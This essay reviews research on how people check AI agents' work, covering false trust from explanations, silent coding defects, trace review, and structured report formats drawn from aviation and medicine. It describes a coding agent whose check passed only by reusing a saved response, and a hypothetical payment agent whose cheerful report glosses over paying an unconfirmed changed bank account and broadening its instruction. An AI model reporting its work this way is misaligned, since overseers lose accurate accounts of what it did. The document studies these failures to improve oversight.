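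Explanations of a model's answers can lead people to accept wrong ones. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people accepted more of a model's answers after they saw its reasoning or an explanation. Of the answers people accepted after reading the full reasoning, 42 percent were wrong. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was lowest when people saw points both for and against the answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when its reasoning was flawed. Longer explanations also raise readers' confidence, so they can be more persuasive without being more accurate.

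These experiments varied how the material was organized and what it included, but rarely how human it sounded, so they are better evidence for stating requirements and assumptions than for using a plain tone. They also don't isolate the effect of predictable form. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, used a fixed template for every format, including the prose. The two experiments on redesigned traces for web agents had only 12 and 14 participants, too few to detect a modest improvement in accuracy.

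### Defects that pass the tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, looked more closely at where checking goes wrong. In their main experiment, 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the provided tests in two (a visible failure), and contained an error those tests didn't catch in the other two (a silent defect). The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

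Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. When they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of cases.

People missed the defects even though they were actively checking the agent's work. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges and refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

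In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked beyond the required tests, but only 40 of those checks targeted a particular requirement. Of these, 35 produced evidence of the defect. Participants misread the evidence five times, and four times they recognized the defect but failed to fix it. That left 26 successful repairs, and participants fixed two more defects in other ways.

Most failures occurred because participants never tested the right thing, even though they had a brief that listed all the requirements and could reopen it at any time. A specification that lists requirements may therefore do little good unless it also shows which ones nobody has tested.

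Programming skill seems to matter more than familiarity with agents. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who seldom did.

### What logs and gaze revealed

The researchers also recorded participants' typing, cursor movements, gaze and heart rate to see whether any of these could show that someone was checking properly. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. They weren't typing for 62 percent of the time when they fixed the defect and 43 percent when they missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. But repairing a defect takes time, so finding it may partly explain the longer sessions.

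Gaze didn't reliably indicate whether a participant would fix a defect. Across all the tasks, participants who fixed a defect shifted their gaze less often. But among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, their eyes came to rest on something more often when they succeeded. Heart rate and breathing didn't distinguish success from failure.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this is a hint at most. Participants also fixed 51 percent of the silent defects in the second half of the session, after seeing their results for the first three tasks, up from 28 percent in the first half. Their confidence hardly changed.

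### How developers check agents at work

Developers' habits at work resemble those that caused trouble in the experiments. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in the summer of 2025 (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). Few watched an agent while it worked. The developers instead restricted what it could do, agreed on a plan with it, split the work into small tasks and reviewed the code afterwards.

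To save time, many developers treated a good plan as evidence of good work, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Some skimmed the agent's summaries for anything odd. Others trusted the agent more when they knew less about the task, such as when it involved an unfamiliar programming language. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when the results matched, which helps only if the agents don't make the same mistakes.

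Some developers reviewed code more strictly. One read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on him to know exactly how the code worked. But even careful reviewers had to start their review again after each correction, since an agent asked to fix one thing might change something else.

These interviews can't show how many defects each habit let through. In *Hedwig* (2026), a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones. More frequent approval requests could backfire because people may stop reading them, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue".

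### Pointing out choices the agent didn't mention

Another approach is to have a second AI system read the trace and tell the user which decisions to check. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight language models could do this. In one test, they made changes to a program's behavior that its existing tests didn't catch, such as replacing an exact-match requirement with a looser measure of similarity. In another, they deleted requirements from a task description, and the model had to identify what the program did that the description no longer specified.

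A third test used 100 real coding sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The models had to identify that decision and cite the evidence for it. When they read the original trace, they cited at least one of the right passages in about 50 percent of the sessions on average.

Sun and colleagues then reorganized each trace by fixed rules, so the same trace always produced the same layout. The layout grouped each user request with the actions and reply that followed, and linked everything to its source. With this layout, the average rose to about 56 percent. The gains were larger in tests on program code, although a few models did slightly worse on some measures.

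They also added the method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks. In one, the agent's check of an online service passed only because it reused a saved response, so the check didn't show whether the live connection worked. Codex told the user about this only when it had the review system. The other four cases had similar results, but five cases are too few to show how often the system would miss a problem or raise a false alarm in ordinary use.

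Nobody in this work tested whether human reviewers caught more errors as a result. A short list of flagged choices could easily make a reviewer think there is nothing else to check. But two participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study suspected that some assumptions were missing when the interface listed few or none.

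## How should output be written when a person has to check it?

The wording and layout of an agent's report also matter, because a reader can miss assumptions that the agent states in friendly prose. Several professions faced a similar problem long before AI agents existed, and they often replace ordinary speech with set words in a set order when one person has to catch another's mistakes.

### Set words on the radio

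Pilots and air traffic controllers use standard phraseology, a small vocabulary with fixed meanings. "Roger" means only that the speaker has received the last message, while "wilco" means that the speaker will also do what it asks. When a controller gives an instruction, the pilot repeats the important parts, a step called readback. The controller listens to the readback and corrects any mistakes.

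A pilot's readback shows the controller what the pilot understood. Standard wording makes the readback easier to check, because the controller knows in advance how a correct reply should sound.

In February 1989 a controller near Kuala Lumpur told a Flying Tiger Line cargo plane to "descend two four zero zero", meaning 2,400 feet. The crew heard "two" as "to" and read back "four zero zero". The readback was meant to catch such errors, but the controller didn't correct it, and the plane hit a hillside, killing all four people on board. The standard wording, "descend to two thousand four hundred feet", would have been much harder to mishear as 400 feet.

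Aviation also reserves some words for a single purpose. At Tenerife in 1977, the co-pilot of a KLM jet radioed that it was "now at takeoff" as it began to accelerate, and the controller thought the plane was waiting in position. The KLM jet hit another jet on the runway, and 583 people died. Pilots and controllers now say "take-off" only when they give, repeat or cancel permission to take off, and otherwise say "departure". A company could similarly require an AI agent that pays bills to write "paid" in its reports only when the bank has confirmed the transfer.

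No fixed vocabulary covers every situation. Pilots switch to plain language when something unusual happens, and a report with a fixed format likewise needs room for whatever its designer didn't foresee.

### Handing over patients

I-PASS is a widely used structure for telling the next doctor about each patient at the end of a shift. Its letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness (which includes plans for what might go wrong) and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor sums up what she has heard.

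Amy Starmer and colleagues (2014) tested the method in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*. They studied 10,740 admissions to children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada, comparing the six months before the program with six months after it. The doctors who classified suspected errors did not know which period a case came from. Medical errors fell 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell 30 percent. Handovers took about as long as before.

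The fall in errors can't be credited to the structure alone. Starmer and colleagues also gave the doctors a workshop, role-playing exercises and feedback from senior staff who watched their handovers, and ran a campaign to change habits on the wards. *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* describes the intervention as a bundle of teaching, mnemonic and electronic tool, and *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* points out that the evidence for fewer errors comes from the whole bundle, used by doctors in training. Starmer and colleagues also had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as usual, so part of the fall might have happened anyway. Harm that nobody could have prevented hardly changed, though, which makes it less likely that the later patients were simply healthier.

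A team can also follow the format without any visible benefit to patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 electronic handovers. Eight of the nine items they targeted were still better after 18 months, but they found no significant change in outcomes such as readmissions and urinary infections. These outcomes have many causes besides poor handovers, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

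Getting people to keep using a format is hard. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* describes this as the method's most evident limitation. In a 2016 study, however, an electronic template raised compliance from 73 to 96 percent and halved communication errors. Software can produce the same headings every time, but some of the benefit to doctors may come from filling in the form themselves. A doctor who has nothing to write under contingency plans may realise that she hasn't made any. A language model can fill in that line with a plausible sentence, and the incoming doctor can't tell from it whether anyone has made a plan.

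### Standard words for probability

Intelligence analysts have tried to standardise expressions of doubt. In 1951 an American estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped write the estimate, meant a chance of about 65 percent. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their figures ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

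The US intelligence agencies now have a scale of seven terms for probability. For example, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" means 80 to 95, and "almost certain" means 95 to 99. But a reader who doesn't know the scale will use her own. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested this with 924 people. Without guidance, 32 percent of readers' interpretations matched the official ranges. When the text gave the range in brackets after each term, 66 percent did. Putting the ranges in a table that readers could open, or in a box that appeared under the cursor, helped little.

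An AI system that uses words like "very likely" should always print the probability range beside them. The range also lets a supervisor test the system's claims. If a system marks 50 statements as "very likely (80–95%)", between 40 and 47 of them should be true. If only 30 are, she knows to treat the phrase as a weaker claim until somebody fixes the system. First-person expressions of doubt helped readers reject wrong medical answers, and a system can still use them with a standard scale by writing, for example, "I think this is likely (55–80%)", which is both natural and precise.

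### What a fixed format can cost a language model

If a form puts the answer before the reasoning, a language model may have to commit to an answer too early, because it writes one token after another, whereas a doctor can think first and fill in the form afterwards.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses an overtime pay problem as an example. Eliza earns $10 an hour for her first 40 hours and 1.2 times as much after that, and she works 45 hours. A model that reasons in steps writes that 40 hours earn $400, that five more at $12 earn $60, and that the total is $460. If the model has to reply in JSON, a format of labelled fields that programs can read, and "answer" is the first field, it has to write the total before any of these steps. When GPT-3.5 used a strict JSON mode in a test of joining the last letters of several words, it put the answer before the reasons every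 time.

The researchers also gave models school math problems and varied how much of the format they prescribed. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over differently worded prompts.

| Model | Ordinary text | JSON, fields left open | JSON, fields prescribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
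| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

Three of the four models did much worse with prescribed fields, but not all for the same reason. About 60 percent of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON replies to these problems had formatting errors that kept a program from reading them, so its score may have dropped more because of broken JSON than bad arithmetic. GPT-3.5 hardly ever made such errors but still lost 27 points. Scores also varied a great deal with the wording of the prompt.

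Strict formats did no harm, and sometimes helped, on tasks where the model chose from a list. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for instance, became much better at picking a diagnosis from 49 diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format prevented errors by limiting the possible answers. In the pharmacist's record, the dosing interval would suit a fixed list better than the explanation of an unusual dose would.

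Will Kurt of .txt, a company that makes software for structured output and so has an interest in the result, sharply criticized the paper in *Say What You Mean* (2024). He argued that the researchers had given the models worse prompts for JSON than for ordinary text. When he repeated the three reasoning tests on Llama 3 8B with better-matched prompts, the structured answers scored slightly higher on all of them. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) also found small gains from enforcing a format. Even in the original paper, a newer model, GPT-4o mini, scored only about three points lower on the mathematics problems with a better method of enforcement, and three points higher on the last-letter task.

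The large losses therefore seem to come more from bad prompts, fields in the wrong order and weak models than from structure itself. All of these models are now old. Many current models write out their reasoning before they start the reply, so a format that applies only to the reply doesn't constrain the reasoning. A hospital should still test its own system, for example by running a few hundred old cases with and without the record format.

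### Reasoning first, reporting second

For a model that doesn't reason separately, the remedy is to have it answer in ordinary language first and then convert the answer into the required form. When Tam and colleagues tried this, most models scored nearly the same as they did with ordinary text. Llama 3 8B did slightly worse because it sometimes made mistakes in the conversion.

A model might reason its way to 250 mg and then write 500 mg in the dose field of the record. A pharmacist who reads only the record would not see the discrepancy. A simple program could compare the figures in the reasoning and the record and flag any that differ, but it would miss cases where both have the same wrong figure.

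The form must also allow for missing information. If the kidney field accepts only a number, a model with no test result has to invent one, and the pharmacist gets no warning that the result is missing. A better form would accept "no result found" and require a date for any result.

### A payment run, rewritten

Suppose a finance manager has an agent that pays her company's suppliers. On Friday afternoon it sends her this report:

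"Hi! Great news, the payment run is all done! I've paid everyone who was due this week, £182,340 in total. A couple of invoices looked a bit odd, so I've set those aside for now. I've also updated Harlow Print's bank details, so they're all sorted. Have a lovely weekend!"

Here is the same run as a fixed record, with details that the message left out.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Asked | "Pay all approved supplier invoices due by Friday 11 December." |
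| Done | Paid 46 of 48 invoices, £182,340 in total. Held 2, £9,150 in total. |
| Assumed | Harlow Print's new bank details, which came by email on 8 December, are genuine. |
| Not checked | Harlow Print's new details, by phone. Delivery of the goods on 5 paid invoices. |
| Needs a decision | Harlow Print, £14,600: confirm the account or ask the bank to recall the payment. Held invoices: both match invoices paid in November. Pay or reject? |

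Software should copy the manager's instruction word for word into the first field. She can then see that the friendly message changed "approved" invoices to "everyone who was due", and check whether the agent paid any that nobody had approved. She can't use this field to catch a mistake in the instruction itself. If she forgot that one supplier had agreed to wait until January, the record will still look correct.

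"Everyone" and "a couple" can't both be right, but a reader in a hurry may not notice. In the second field, 46 and 2 have to add up to 48, which she can check at a glance. The total is more useful if it comes from the bank's confirmation, because the agent's own figure only repeats what it has recorded. Even then, the count won't include an invoice that never reached the list, such as one in a mailbox the agent doesn't read.

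The third field makes the biggest difference. The message presents Harlow Print's new account as a small favour, although criminals often steal money by sending companies false notices of changed bank details. Listing the new account as an assumption gives the manager a reason to question it. In the experiments with web agents, people caught more wrong answers when a summary stated the agent's assumptions, though the study was small. The manager still sees only the assumptions that the agent lists, so this field would not alert her if the agent treated an invoice in euros as one in pounds without flagging the choice.

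Ordinary prose doesn't show which checks were skipped. The fourth field works best if the company draws up a standard list of checks, covering bank details, duplicates, delivery and tax, and software fills in the field with every check on the list that has no evidence behind it. If the agent fills in the field itself, it may leave out a check that it wrongly reports as complete. But a standard list can't include a check for a kind of fraud that the company has never come across.

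The message wishes the manager a lovely weekend but includes no request. The last field of the record lists two decisions for her to make and the amount at risk in the first. But the record also comes too late, because the agent has already sent £14,600 to an account that nobody confirmed. It would be better for the agent to produce the same record before it pays, with "To do" in place of "Done", so that the manager could stop one payment and let the others go through.

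The manager may also stop reading the last two fields if both are "None" every Friday. The company could put what has changed since last week at the top, and add a line for remarks that stays blank unless the agent has something unusual to report. These changes might keep her attention, but that is a guess.

### Should AI voices sound robotic?

The finance manager's company can choose its own report format, but some writers want a rule for everyone, at least for speech. *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (Schneier on Security, 2025), an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, proposes that every talking AI use a ring modulator to make its voice sound robotic. The same device was used for the Daleks' voices in the television series *Doctor Who*.

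A ring modulator multiplies the voice by a steady low tone. With a 30-hertz tone, a part of the voice at 200 hertz becomes two parts, at 170 and 230 hertz. The new frequencies don't fit the regular pattern of a human voice's overtones, so the result sounds metallic. Mixing in the original voice weakens the effect. Schneier and Raghavan suggest a tone between 30 and 80 hertz and a strength of at least 20 percent, and they produced their samples with 50 lines of code.

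An audio effect on a neural voice is meant to let people recognise a machine within a second, in any language, without waiting for an announcement. It doesn't make the machine predictable. The voice can still skip a word, and the system behind it can still phrase the same booking in five different ways.

Some readers of the blog objected that the samples sounded more like a bad phone connection than like robots, and others found them unpleasant. One reader with some hearing loss could barely understand the stronger sample, although the essay says the effect doesn't reduce intelligibility. Others preferred a flatter voice or an opening sentence such as "I'm a bot". Several pointed out that criminals would leave the effect out. Schneier and Raghavan accept this, but expect most AI speech to come from large companies that could adopt a standard.

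The proposal also makes no exception for people who already know they are listening to a machine. A blind programmer who uses a neural voice for eight hours a day would gain nothing from the effect and might find it tiring. The same goes for someone who has lost the ability to speak and uses a synthetic copy of her own voice. A rule that covered only calls to strangers would keep most of the benefit and avoid these problems.

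### Choosing a style

Developers have mostly left the choice of tone to users. Anthropic introduced concise, formal and explanatory styles for Claude in 2024. In November 2025 OpenAI offered several preset styles in ChatGPT, including Friendly, Professional and Efficient (previously called Robot). A month later it added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji.

These settings suit someone who works alone and knows what she likes. They are less useful for supervision, because a style affects the general manner of a reply but doesn't fix its headings or terms. If two pharmacists choose different styles for the same queue of records, anyone who takes over has to get used to both. A hospital could fix the fields and their order for everybody, and let each pharmacist choose the settings that affect only her, such as text size or voice speed.

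Some companies also limit how human their products may seem. Microsoft's design guidance, *Responsible AI*, warns that misuse of tone can lead people to rely on a system too much, and tells designers not to suggest that an AI has emotions or social bonds. It also restricts first-person language, so a designer who follows it strictly could remove useful hedges such as "I'm not sure".

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, objects in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) to training models to act as though they had feelings. He also criticises Anthropic for telling Claude in its constitution that its moral status is uncertain, because he fears that people couldn't control a system that believed it had rights. Marks and colleagues, at Anthropic, worried that training a model to deny emotions could make it less honest. Both sides want a model that people can keep under control,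 but neither argument establishes how a report for a reviewer should sound.

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public comment. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules to finish it. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

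The rule about failing may be more useful to a supervisor than a rule about tone. If models follow it, the finance manager can predict that an agent without permission to change bank details will stop and say so, whatever tone or format it uses. But a model may not follow a written rule, so she would also want the bank's software to block the change.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for oversight and disclosure, which start at different times. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required developers to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one directly. Developers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, according to the European Commission. For some systems on the market before that date, the duty to mark content began only on 2 December.

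The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) appeared in July. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the first duty covers chatbots, voice assistants, humanoid robots and AI agents, but not simple rule-based replies. William Fry, another firm, adds that an agent must disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. Article 50, like the ring modulator, is meant to help people recognise AI, so an agent that phones Harlow Print about a bank account would have to disclose both facts but could then speak as naturally as its developer liked.

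Article 14 comes closer to predictability. It requires developers to design high-risk systems, including some used in hiring, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, so that the people in charge can supervise them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these people must be able to understand a system's "capacities and limitations", notice unexpected performance, interpret the output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias.

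The article doesn't prescribe a tone or a layout, and a developer might try to meet it with a fixed record, a well-designed trace or a training course. The part about awareness is probably the weakest, because instructions and training have not reliably stopped people from following bad advice.

The rules on oversight are also not yet in force. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws already cover (European Parliament, *AI Act* timeline, 2025, updated October 2026). The pharmacist's system would probably fall into the second group if it counts as a medical device. The two standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only the standard on quality management was ready. Until the others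 are ready, developers have little official guidance on what a supervisor's screen should look like.

### When warmth matters more

A fixed record can be the wrong format when the reader isn't supervising the system. Someone who writes to a chatbot because her father has died doesn't want a reply with headings for what the chatbot assumed and what it didn't check, and she may stop writing if she gets one.

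There is some evidence that machines can give emotional support. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that people felt more heard after reading a message written by an AI than after reading one written by a person. They felt less heard once they knew an AI had written it. Disclosure thus reduces the benefit where people most want warmth, but hiding the source would now be illegal in the EU and would deceive people when they are vulnerable.

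A warm reply also needs checking, perhaps more than most. Models trained to be warm made more mistakes, especially when users said they were sad. The bereaved woman can't be expected to look for these mistakes, so somebody else has to. A service could show her an ordinary conversation and give a clinician a record of it in a fixed format, listing any mention of self-harm, any advice about medicine and any question the system didn't answer. The record should link to the exact words, because a summary that leaves out one alarming sentence would look like a summary of a harmless conversation.

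The pharmacist could use two versions too. She approves the six-field record, and the patient gets a friendly leaflet that explains how to take the tablets. If a language model writes the whole leaflet, it could change the dose she has checked. It would be safer for the model to write only the sentences around the dose, and for ordinary software to copy the dose from the approved record.

A format helps only people who know it, so first-time users may need fuller wording. People new to screen readers preferred a humanlike voice at a normal speed, and a new finance manager may likewise find "Not checked: delivery, 5 invoices" too brief to act on. For her first few weeks, the record could add a sentence to each field, such as "I couldn't find proof that these goods arrived, so please ask the warehouse before the next run." She could switch these sentences off later. The fields should stay in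 the same places in both versions, so that what she learns from the longer one still applies to the shorter one.
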